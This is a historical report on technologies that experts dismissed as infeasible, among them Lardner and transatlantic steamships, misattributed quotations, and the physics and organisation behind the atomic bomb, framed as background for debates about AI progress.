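# Technologies judged infeasible and then achieved quickly: the Manhattan Project, other precedents, and what they imply for AI

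## What does it mean to say that a technology is infeasible?

Experts have several times judged a large engineering project impossible or impractical a few years before engineers completed it. The best documented case is the atomic bomb, which leading physicists doubted was possible in the 1930s. The United States exploded one in 1945. Powered flight is probably the most familiar case. People who argue about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance cite this history, some to warn against confident doubt and others only to explain why AI is different.

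To count how often the doubters were wrong, we first need to know what they denied. In this report, a "dismissal" is an expert's stated judgement that something cannot be done, or cannot be done at an affordable cost or within a useful time. Several distinct claims fit that definition, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Four claims in one word

Some proposals conflict with a law of nature. An engine that kept a ship moving forever without fuel would have to create energy from nothing, which is physically impossible. To refute the claim that such a machine is infeasible, someone must either build it and let others measure it, or show that the law holds but the doubter misapplied it, for example by overlooking a source of energy.

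A weaker claim is that no known method would work. In the 1830s promoters proposed to run steamships directly between Britain and New York. In a lecture that the *Liverpool Albion* reported on 14 December 1835, the Irish science writer Dionysius Lardner calculated how far such a ship could travel on the coal it carried. He assumed a ship of 800 tons with engines of 200 horsepower, which he thought the best size for the trade. It could carry 400 tons of coal and would burn 20 tons a day. With 100 tons held back for emergencies, the coal would last 15 days. At the 170 miles a day that Mediterranean mail steamers averaged, the ship would cover 2,550 miles, which is less than the distance from Liverpool to New York. Lardner wanted the steamers to start from the west coast of Ireland instead and to stop at Newfoundland and Halifax.

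One working method refutes a claim of this kind, even if the doubter never examined that method. Lardner's calculations were right for the ship he chose, but the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a bigger one. A ship's room for coal grows roughly with the cube of its dimensions, while the resistance of the water grows only with the square. A ship twice as long, wide and deep holds eight times the coal but needs only about four times the power at the same speed, so it can steam for about twice as many days. The *History of Steam Navigation*, a chronicle from the 1880s, quotes a London magazine's report from March 1837 that two ships being built for the direct route, one of them Brunel's *Great Western*, would each carry coal for 25 days. The *Great Western* reached New York in April 1838 with about 200 tons of coal left.

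A voyage can be possible and still lose money. In the 1850s Lardner maintained that this had always been his objection, and that steam lines across the Atlantic might start but could not last without a considerable government subsidy. Only the accounts of an unsubsidised line could refute that, since a single crossing would not show whether a line could last. Claims about cost also depend on who is paying, because a government that wants its mail carried or a war won may spend more than any merchant would.

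Finally, a doubter may dispute only the date by which something will be achieved. The company behind the *British Queen*, the other of the two ships, ordered her in the summer of 1836 and hoped to open the route. Then the firm building her engines went bankrupt, and she was not launched until May 1838, a month after the *Great Western* had arrived in New York. Anyone who had predicted in 1836 that she would be too late would have been right, even though it was possible to build her. Only delivery before the deadline refutes such a forecast, so a later writer who quotes it without the deadline can make a correct prediction look foolish.

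### First demonstration and useful production

In this report, "achieved quickly" means achieved within about ten years of being judged infeasible. Ten years is a convention, but it is long enough for a large construction project and short enough that we could fairly have expected the doubter to foresee the result.

Deciding when a technology has been achieved is harder. The *Royal William*, a steamer built at Quebec, crossed the Atlantic from Nova Scotia to the Isle of Wight in 1833, covering about 2,500 miles in seventeen days. Its owners then sold it to the Spanish government, and it opened no regular service. Five years later, the owners of the unfinished *British Queen* chartered the *Sirius*, which Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space* describes as a former coastal packet of 700 tons. It steamed from Cork to New York in nineteen days and arrived on 23 April 1838,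 a few hours ahead of the *Great Western*. The New York press declared the experiment a complete success, then asked whether such ships could "be made to pay".

For a long time, Atlantic steamship lines needed subsidies to survive. The *Great Western*'s owners failed to win a mail contract, ran their second ship aground, and collapsed. Samuel Cunard won a contract, and his line received £55,000 a year from the British government in 1839 and £173,340 by 1852, when it was sailing every week. Looking back over the years to 1851, Lardner declared that the unsubsidised project had "signally failed", as he had said it would. The *History of Steam Navigation* agrees with him about those years, but adds that larger ships, better fuel economy and American farm cargoes later made the trade profitable. The time from Lardner's 1835 lecture to success was therefore less than three years if the test is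 a crossing, but well over a decade if the test is a line that supports itself.

Between those two dates comes scale-up, the step from a laboratory result or a single prototype to production in the quantity needed. A prototype can succeed with hand-picked parts and no customers, but a factory or a shipping line needs a steady supply of materials and trained people, and it has to work under ordinary conditions. Many dismissals concern only scale-up, so a successful demonstration does not refute them.

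### Selection bias and base rates

By 1853 newspapers were already using the story of Lardner to answer experts who doubted a new technology. That year much of the New York press greeted the *Ericsson*, a ship whose engines ran on hot air instead of steam, as the end of the steam age. *Scientific American* had argued that hot air could not compete. The *Louisville Journal* replied that scientific men had also proved that steam could not cross the Atlantic, and that some stubborn people in Bristol had done it anyway.

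Scientific American replied in March, in *Scientific Papers—Dr. Lardner and Newspapers*, by comparing two voyages from New York to Alexandria on the Potomac. The steamship *Baltic* had taken 33 hours under way, while the hot-air ship *Ericsson* had taken 73 by its supporters' own figures. Hot air never replaced steam at sea, and the doubters whom the *Journal* had dismissed were right.

The *Journal*'s reasoning shows selection bias, the error of judging from a sample picked by its outcome. Suppose experts dismissed 200 projects and 20 of them succeeded anyway. An anthology of famous mistakes will contain only those 20, because correct dismissals are less interesting to read about. A reader who has only the anthology will see experts wrong every time, although they were wrong in one case out of ten.

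That one in ten is the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases. Calculating it requires a denominator, here the 200. Collections of mistaken predictions do not supply one, and neither would a sceptic's list of failed technologies headed by the *Ericsson*. The cases must also be comparable. People have dismissed both perpetual-motion machines and unprofitable shipping lines, but the record of one is a poor guide to the prospects of the other, and a rate calculated from both would apply to neither.

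### Famous quotations that fail a check

Some of the quotations in the anthologies are also false. The best known is probably "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which Charles Duell, head of the United States Patent Office, supposedly told President McKinley in 1899. When a company used the line in an advertising campaign in 1985, the retired librarian Samuel Sass wrote to ask for its source. According to *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989), the company replied with the titles of two popular books. One of them, *The Experts Speak* by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky (1984), cited the other, by Chris Morgan and David Langford (1981), which gave no source.

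Sass then read Duell's report for 1899. In it Duell asked Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system, and showed that the number of patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". But this was a flourish about how fast patents were multiplying, and in the same report he planned for more of them.

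Later searches have traced the story further back, but not to its source. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, found the exact words in the humour magazine *Punch*'s almanack for 1899, where an office boy says them to a visiting genius. He also found printed versions of the tale of the resigning patent official that dated it first to 1833, then to 1883, then to 1836. A Georgia newspaper had printed the version with McKinley by 1976, so Morgan and Langford did not make it up. The earliest close match in O'Toole (2023), *Anecdote Origin*, comes from an 1883 trade journal, which describes an unnamed examiner who had decided some forty years earlier that invention was finished and taken up portrait painting.

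Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." Bott (2005), in *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Watson's biographer Kevin Maney checked about half a dozen such sayings from the technology industry and found one genuine, which was not Watson's. Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace the wording no further back than a 1981 book by Morgan and Langford, and in *Our Daily Bleg* he asks readers for anything older. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had printed a related story in 1965, but it gave five as the limit for the American economy, not the world.

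IBM says the famous underestimate is a garbled version of a remark by Watson's son about unexpectedly high demand. In April 1953, Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders that the company had taken the plans for one model, the 701, to about twenty potential customers, expecting five orders, and had received eighteen.

Some remarks of this sort are real. Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote in 1946 that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. *Three digital computers*, a mailing-list post, quotes a man who remembered the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree telling him, around 1951, that the three machines then under construction would do all the calculations Britain would ever need. *Resurrection*, a journal of computing history, gives the number as four. Both men were wrong about demand for computers, but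 neither doubted that a computer could be built.

Lardner's case is more awkward, because he did say something. In the popular version he proved that a steamship could not cross the Atlantic. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner*, a short biography, repeats it and gives water resistance as his reason. His defenders objected early. In August 1853 a politician and a farming journal both told the story, and the reply, Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented*, was that Lardner had never asserted anything of the kind. The defence has a good document behind it. *The Times* reported him in August 1836 as telling a scientific meeting in Bristol that he considered the voyage practicable and only urged caution, since a failed first attempt would set the whole project back. (Lardner himself later misdated the meeting to 1837.)

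But the defence also goes too far. The *Liverpool Albion* reported in 1835 that Lardner had called the direct voyage from New York to Liverpool "perfectly chimerical" and compared it to a voyage to the moon. In March 1837, a year before the *Sirius* sailed, a London magazine called the moon remark famous and said he had repeated it in Bristol, so nobody invented it after the crossing to embarrass him. His statement that he had only ever raised a commercial objection dates from the 1850s, when he had a reputation to protect. Most likely, he was claiming in 1835 that no known method would work, since he limited his verdict to "the present state of the steamboat". He softened that claim in Bristol the next summer, if *The Times* reported him fairly. People later forgot the qualification and remembered him as saying that the voyage was physically impossible.

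From here on, a dismissal counts as evidence only if we can establish who said it, when, about which method, and in what source. The remarks attributed to Duell and Watson don't qualify because they lack a source. Lardner's qualifies, but only as a statement made in December 1835 about a direct run by steamers of about 800 tons, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the legend. Hartree's qualifies with the caution that it rests on a listener's memory and the number in it varies.

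## Why did leading physicists doubt that an atomic bomb could be built?

Physicists had different reasons for doubting that an atomic bomb could be built. In 1933 they knew of no way to release the energy of atoms on a large scale. By 1939 they had a possible way, and they argued instead about how much of a very rare material a bomb would need and what it would cost to produce. In Germany the main question became whether anyone could finish a bomb before the war ended.

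### Rutherford's "moonshine"

By 1933 physicists knew that the nucleus, the tiny core that holds almost all of an atom's mass, contains far more energy than any chemical fuel. They could release a little of it by firing particles at a target. On 11 September of that year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester not to expect useful power from such experiments. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

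This remark, unlike the sayings of Duell and Watson, has a good source. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the *Times* report and a similar one from *Nature*. Today in Science History has another version, in which Rutherford calls the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing". The versions differ in wording but agree on the speaker, date and subject.

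Rutherford was talking about beams of protons from John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new accelerator. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so most of the protons fired at a target lose their energy without reaching a nucleus. A proton that does hit one may release more energy than it brought, but the machine also has to supply energy for all the protons that miss. Rutherford concluded that on average the process would not yield energy, and he was right. But he dismissed every way of getting power from transforming atoms as moonshine, when his argument ruled out only this method.

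The historian John Jenkin argues, in a passage that Backreaction quotes, that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release nuclear energy, and that his public scepticism was "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating weapon. Rutherford may well have had the motive. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might unleash the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. But he could have feared such a weapon and still thought it remote, and the physics he gave in Leicester was sound. If Jenkin is right, the most famous dismissal of atomic energy was not an honest expert judgement, so it is not evidence of how well experts judge.

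The first atomic bomb exploded almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech, too late to count as "achieved quickly" under the ten-year convention. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which is closer to what he was discussing, started up in Chicago in December 1942, a little over nine years after the speech.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, took the speech as a challenge. According to Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, he was waiting for a traffic light in Southampton Row that autumn when he saw a way round Rutherford's difficulty. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could strike two more nuclei, then four, then eight, in a chain reaction. Szilard did not know of an element that behaved this way, but he patented the idea and passed the patent to the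 British Navy to keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other physicist who thought of a chain reaction before 1939, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union.

### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei can split when struck by neutrons. This process, called fission, breaks a nucleus into two pieces of similar size and releases about 200 million electronvolts, roughly fifty million times the energy from burning one atom of carbon. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it.

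A chain reaction also requires the splitting nucleus to release spare neutrons, and in January 1939 nobody had detected any. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject, and he asked Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi. Fermi replied that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. The story comes from Szilard's reminiscences, published after his death. The wording therefore depends on his memory, and he was arguing with Fermi at the time.

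Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. If it didn't, no engineer could have changed that, so his doubt comes closer than any other in this history to a claim of physical impossibility. But he still gave it one chance in ten, and the question was soon settled. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published a measurement in *Nature* showing that fission did release enough neutrons.

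### Bohr's two objections

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in 1939 that the atoms split by slow neutrons were uranium-235. Uranium-238 absorbs so many neutrons without splitting that a block of natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction.

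There are two ways around this. One is to mix the uranium with a light material such as water or graphite, which slows the neutrons. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so the chain reaction can continue despite the losses. Reactors like the one Fermi built in Chicago work this way. The other way is to remove the uranium-238.

In 1939 most physicists imagined a bomb that used neutrons slowed by a light material, and Bohr had a good argument against it. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) explains that he expected the reaction to stop at a few thousand degrees, because the atoms of the light material would by then be moving too fast to slow any neutrons. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, reached the same conclusion by calculating the speed of the reaction.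 They wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) that the number of slow neutrons would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7. Once the heat had burst the container, the uranium would need only about that long to expand so far that the neutrons escaped, so the explosion would be about as strong as one from ordinary explosives.

So Bohr was right about the bomb he had in mind, much as Lardner was right about an 800-ton steamer. But a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 doesn't need anything to slow the neutrons down, because fast neutrons can split uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls estimated that the number of neutrons in such a bomb would grow by the same factor every four billionths of a second. Starting from a single neutron, it would take about 56 of these steps to produce enough neutrons to split every atom in a kilogram. All the steps together would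 take less than a millionth of a second, so a good part of the uranium would release its energy before the bomb blew itself apart.

Bohr's other objection was that separating the isotopes would cost too much. According to Ord, he said in 1939 that it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". Like Fermi's remark, this one was recalled by a colleague, in this case Edward Teller. Bohr accepted that a bomb was possible but doubted that any country could afford one. He was still sceptical in September 1941, when, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein 2016), he thought the technical difficulties insurmountable. When he saw the American plants during the war, he joked that he had been right, although the project never took as much as half of one per cent of the country's output.

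Some physicists were less doubtful. In May 1939 Joliot-Curie and two colleagues applied for a patent on a uranium explosive. They proposed keeping the material in separate pieces, each too small to explode, and bringing them together to detonate it. But they did not mention separating the isotopes, and they planned to slow the neutrons with hydrogen compounds, so Bohr's first objection would have applied to their bomb.

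### How much uranium-235, and at what price?

Isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical, so no simple chemical reaction will pull uranium-235 out of natural uranium. Separation has to rely on the difference in mass, which is little more than one per cent. Each pass through the equipment enriches the material only slightly, so operators have to repeat the process many times. In 1939 nobody had separated more than traces of uranium-235.

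The amount needed depends on the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. A larger sphere has less surface per kilogram, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical mass, fission produces neutrons as fast as the sphere loses them. A surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back, called a tamper, reduces the critical mass.

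The cost of the explosive is then the number of kilograms in the bomb multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. Ord points out that physicists were very unsure of both numbers, and so even less sure of their product. If each estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the highest plausible cost is ten thousand times the lowest. With a range that wide, a single chemical works might be able to produce the explosive, or it might be too expensive for any state.

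Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass in May 1939, and later writers disagree about what he was estimating. Ord gives the figures as 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector, and says they refer to uranium-235. The physicist Cameron Reed has gone back to the French paper. The sentence that Reed (2004), in *A reader Inquires*, quotes from it gives 40 tonnes, for the oxide U₃O₈. Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, adds that this was oxide of natural composition and that the figure with a reflector was 12 tonnes. The numbers are easy to reconcile, since 40 and 12 metric tonnes are 44 and 13 American tons. On the material Reed is the better guide, because he quotes the original. (His two accounts disagree on whether Perrin meant fast neutrons or slowed ones.)

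Perrin and the Birmingham physicists made their estimates for different materials. Perrin had not considered a bomb of pure uranium-235, so his figure gave no reason to think one would be too heavy. The estimate for uranium-235 therefore did not fall from tons to a pound within a year, though people often tell the story that way.

Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. According to Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), Peierls had published a suitable formula a few months earlier but hadn't put any numbers into it. The two men now did so and got a critical mass of about 600 grams. The plain-language part of their memorandum to the British government gave a "critical size" of "about one pound".

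To separate the uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls planned to use thermal diffusion, in which a uranium gas circulates between a hot surface and a cold one and the lighter isotope collects near the top. They estimated that a plant with 100,000 tubes, each a metre and a half long, would produce 100 grams of 90 per cent pure uranium-235 a day, enough for a critical mass every six days. They called the cost "certainly not prohibitive" and thought a German plant might be too small to attract attention.

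### The error in the memorandum

Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, which made the bomb look practical, was far too optimistic about both the amount of uranium-235 needed and the difficulty of separating it. The critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, about 77 times their estimate. At 100 grams a day, their plant would have needed 460 days to make that much. Thermal diffusion also worked badly on uranium. The Germans tried it and gave up in the autumn of 1941, and the Americans later used it only to raise the uranium-235 content from 0.7 to 0.86 per cent.

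The error in the mass came mainly from the value assumed for uranium-235's fission cross section, which is the effective target area a nucleus presents to neutrons that could split it. Nobody had measured this for fast neutrons. Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and they assumed 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The modern value is about 1.2 barns.

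A neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before splitting a nucleus if the cross section were 10 barns and the metal had a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. The formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a ball of that size weighs about 600 grams. Halving the cross section doubles the distance and therefore the critical radius, and since mass grows with the cube of the radius, the ball becomes eight times heavier.

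By the same formula, 1.2 barns would give well over 300 kilograms. The true figure is lower for three other reasons. They assumed that no neutrons bounced off nuclei, but many do and so stay inside the metal for longer. Uranium is also denser than they supposed, and each fission releases slightly more neutrons than the 2.3 they used.

Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suggests that the 10 barns came from a measurement made in Paris. That measurement gave 10 to 11 barns for natural uranium, but it counted all collisions, not just fissions. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that the choice was not unreasonable at the time. But Frisch and Peierls knew of a 1939 paper by Bohr and John Wheeler that contained better evidence. It reported fission measurements by the American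 physicist Merle Tuve that implied only about 0.4 barns.

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed the conflict and saw that the critical mass had to be larger. He also suspected, correctly, that Tuve's figure was too low, so he set up a programme at Liverpool to measure the cross section. If Frisch and Peierls had put 0.4 barns into their formula, they would have got a critical mass of more than nine tonnes. Allowing for scattering would have reduced that considerably, but not to anything near a pound, and they might well have agreed with Bohr.

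Frisch and Peierls told the government that the only uncertain point was the critical size, which they had estimated from unconfirmed theory, and that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build. They asked for a small amount of uranium-235 so that someone could check the estimate.

The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. Its members wrote in their 1941 report that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" (opening reproduced in Ptak 2008). By then they thought about 10 kilograms would make a bomb. They estimated the critical mass at 9 kilograms, or 43 in the pessimistic case. The table shows how estimates of the critical mass of a bare sphere changed. Most of the figures come from Mark Chadwick, and the German one comes from Gottstein.

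| Date | Estimate by | Material | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | natural uranium oxide | 40 tonnes |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | uranium-235 | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee | uranium-235 | 9 kg (likely), 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | uranium-235 | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | uranium-235 | 5 kg |
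| Spring 1942 | anonymous report to German Army Ordnance | uranium-235 | 10 to 100 kg |
| Spring 1943 | Los Alamos laboratory | uranium-235 | about 60 kg |
| Modern value | computer simulation | uranium-235 | 46 kg |

In November 1941, the American committee's highest estimate of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb was fifty times its lowest. The United States went ahead without a better estimate, and the MAUD committee's guess at the cost of separating the uranium-235 was far too low. Bohr was arguably a better guide to the size of the plant than the people who showed that a bomb was possible, but he wrongly assumed that no government would build such a plant.

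### Why German officials gave up on a wartime bomb

German Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, called up Werner Heisenberg and other physicists in September 1939 and asked them whether fission had military uses. By 1941, Gottstein writes, Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years to build. He thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and is defending him, but a letter from the time supports this part of the account. In October 1941 Heisenberg told a friend that it was *Phantasterei*, imagination run wild, to think of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction, though he did not rule it out for the distant future.

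German officials cared more about how long a bomb would take than about what it would cost. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results for use in the war, and the army decided to hand the uranium work back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. In a passage that the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes, Speer later recalled Heisenberg telling him that the preparations for production would take "two years at the earliest", even with the strongest support. The government continued to fund a small reactor project but did not order a bomb.

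Popp and colleagues have tested this judgement against what the Americans needed, and they think Heisenberg was "entirely correct" about a uranium bomb. German attempts at thermal diffusion had failed, and work on centrifuges never got past experiments. Copying the American separation plants would have cost far more than Germany could spare, and the plants would have been easy targets for Allied bombers.

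They are less certain about plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Plutonium fissions much as uranium-235 does, and chemists can extract it without separating isotopes because it is a different element from uranium. German physicists knew of this possibility from the summer of 1940. Popp and colleagues think that a well-organised programme begun around then might have produced a few bombs in 1944, though they consider this very unlikely. Their best case assumes no serious delays, and Germany had no working cyclotron, the type of accelerator needed to make the first samples. Germany had also just defeated France in the summer of 1940, and its leaders saw no need for such a weapon.

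The German judgement was right about the war in Europe, even for the United States, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. Heisenberg was wrong about what Germany's enemies could do, and he did not learn this until August.

### What Heisenberg understood

On 6 August 1945 Heisenberg and nine other German scientists were prisoners at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where British intelligence had hidden microphones. When they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." He could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. Hahn asked why he had previously spoken of 50 kilograms. Another prisoner, reasoning as Bohr had in 1939, said that it must have taken "factories large as the United States". Eight days later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture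 on how the bomb worked, and his theory was essentially correct.

Historians and physicists have argued about Heisenberg's two-ton figure since the British released the transcripts in 1992. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, concluded that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon, because he was still repeating a pre-war guess. Robert Jungk's popular 1950s book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* had suggested that the Germans held back on moral grounds, but Heisenberg himself objected to parts of Jungk's account, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation finds little evidence of deliberate sabotage. Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz have proposed that Heisenberg gave Hahn a false figure to keep his real knowledge as a bargaining chip. Gottstein prefers the simpler explanation that Heisenberg had made only rough estimates and had forgotten them after three years on other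 work.

He does seem to have given much lower figures during the war. At a meeting in June 1942, Field Marshal Milch asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city such as London, and Heisenberg reportedly answered about the size of a pineapple. That is close to the size of the uranium-235 alone, since a critical sphere is nearly 18 centimetres across. Historians generally attribute the army report's range of 10 to 100 kilograms to him as well. But these figures come from other people's accounts or an unsigned report, and no calculation behind them has been found. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), a comparison of the wartime estimates, finds that he worked out critical sizes for reactors in 1939 but apparently made no bomb calculation before the Farm Hall lecture.

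The main dispute today is over how hard the German scientists tried. The historian Mark Walker argues that they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, and he attributes Heisenberg's two-ton figure to a "temporary confusion". Popp and colleagues agree with Walker that the German state never launched a bomb project, but they reject his claim about effort. Heisenberg's account of a uranium explosive takes up half a page of a 42-page paper on reactors and describes a reactor running out of control. The army's review of February 1942, based on 140 secret reports, covers the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but omits the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, on which a uranium bomb depends. German physicists also found time to publish some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war.

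On the physics of the bomb, Popp and colleagues have the stronger case. In more than five years of war, nobody in the German project produced an analysis like the one Frisch and Peierls had written in a few days. It is harder to say how much this affected the decision of 1942. Army Ordnance had an estimate that spring of 10 to 100 kilograms for the critical mass, about as good as the one the American committee had given a few months before, so an estimate of several tons probably did not mislead the officials. They had no working method of separating uranium isotopes, and the war was going badly. A German version of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum would not have changed either. It might have made a difference in the summer of 1940, when there was still time to start on plutonium.

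## What did it take to build the bomb in three years?

In the summer of 1942, while German officials were concluding that a bomb would come too late for the war, American officials were preparing to build one. The United States had spent little on the idea until then. The government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000, and Ord puts all American spending up to September 1942 at about $15 million. Over the next three years the country spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much, and built two kinds of bomb.

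The early programme also lacked a reason to hurry. In May 1941 a committee of American scientists advised that a bomb could not be ready before 1945, and a second review in July promised no immediate use for uranium. The report of Britain's MAUD Committee (1941) was far more encouraging, because it explained how to build a bomb, what the plant would cost and when the first bomb could be ready. Ord writes that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it when Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British project, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. But according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the Department of Energy, two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, received a draft in July and acted on it immediately. Both accounts may be true, since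 Bush and Conant could have had the draft while Briggs's scientists did not know about it.

### Groves and the parallel routes

By the spring of 1942 American scientists were working on four ways to obtain the explosive. Gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge were methods of separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The fourth was to make plutonium in a reactor. In May Conant met the research leaders to decide which to develop. They could not tell which would work first, so they recommended developing all four. Pursuing several methods at once, a strategy called parallel routes, is meant to keep one failure from stopping the project.

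The army took over construction that summer, but the project's first commander was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. On 17 September the army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. From then on the Manhattan Project was a crash programme, a project with very large resources, top priority and a deadline. The deadline was the end of the war, and nobody knew when that would be.

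In November 1942 Groves and Conant recommended dropping the centrifuge and taking the other three methods straight to full size. A manufacturer would normally build a pilot plant first, to find faults while they are cheap to fix. The evidence for the three methods was thin. Columbia University's gaseous diffusion group had not yet produced any uranium-235, and nobody had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves wanted for the plutonium work, told him that mass production by 1945 was the best case, and unlikely. On 1 December Groves ordered DuPont to start design and construction, a day before Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran, at half a watt. President Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

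### Separating the uranium

Groves built the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, a new town in Tennessee that grew to 75,000 people. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, fired a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Laboratory instruments already did this well, but in 1940 one would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley enlarged the instrument into a machine he called the calutron, and engineers at Oak Ridge set 96 of its vacuum tanks between huge magnets in an oval called a racetrack. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury, mainly to wind the magnets.

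In January 1943, Groves demanded that the first racetrack start by 1 July, although nobody had broken ground or settled the design of the tanks. It started that autumn and soon failed. Tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. Groves shut the racetrack down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack did little better, and by the end of February 1944 it had made about 200 grams of material that was only 12 per cent uranium-235. A pilot plant would probably have exposed most of these faults, though building one would also have taken time.

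The plant code-named K-25 enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas against a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Molecules containing uranium-235 move about 0.4 per cent faster than the others, so slightly more of them get through. Because the gain at each barrier is so small, even a perfect plant needs well over a thousand stages in a row to reach the purity for a bomb. K-25 had 2,892 tanks, and its buildings formed a U half a mile long.

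Workers began those buildings in September 1943, although nobody could yet make a barrier that was fine enough and resistant to the corrosive gas. Groves had already lowered the plant's enrichment target that summer from nearly pure uranium-235 to about 50 per cent, and he doubled the size of Y-12 to compensate. By July 1944 even the British, who had recommended gaseous diffusion over every other method, had given up on it. Manufacturers eventually produced usable barriers, and the first gas entered the plant in January 1945.

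The third plant used thermal diffusion, a method the uranium committee had considered and rejected in 1940. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, suggested to Groves that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could be fed into Y-12. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant of 2,142 columns running. This plant, S-50, took its steam from the power station at K-25.

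S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 to 0.86 per cent, but even that was useful. A calutron can process only a limited amount of uranium in a day, so if the uranium going in contains about a fifth more uranium-235, about a fifth more comes out. The early steps also take a surprising share of the separation work, with a third of the total going into getting from 0.7 to 3 per cent, according to Popp and colleagues.

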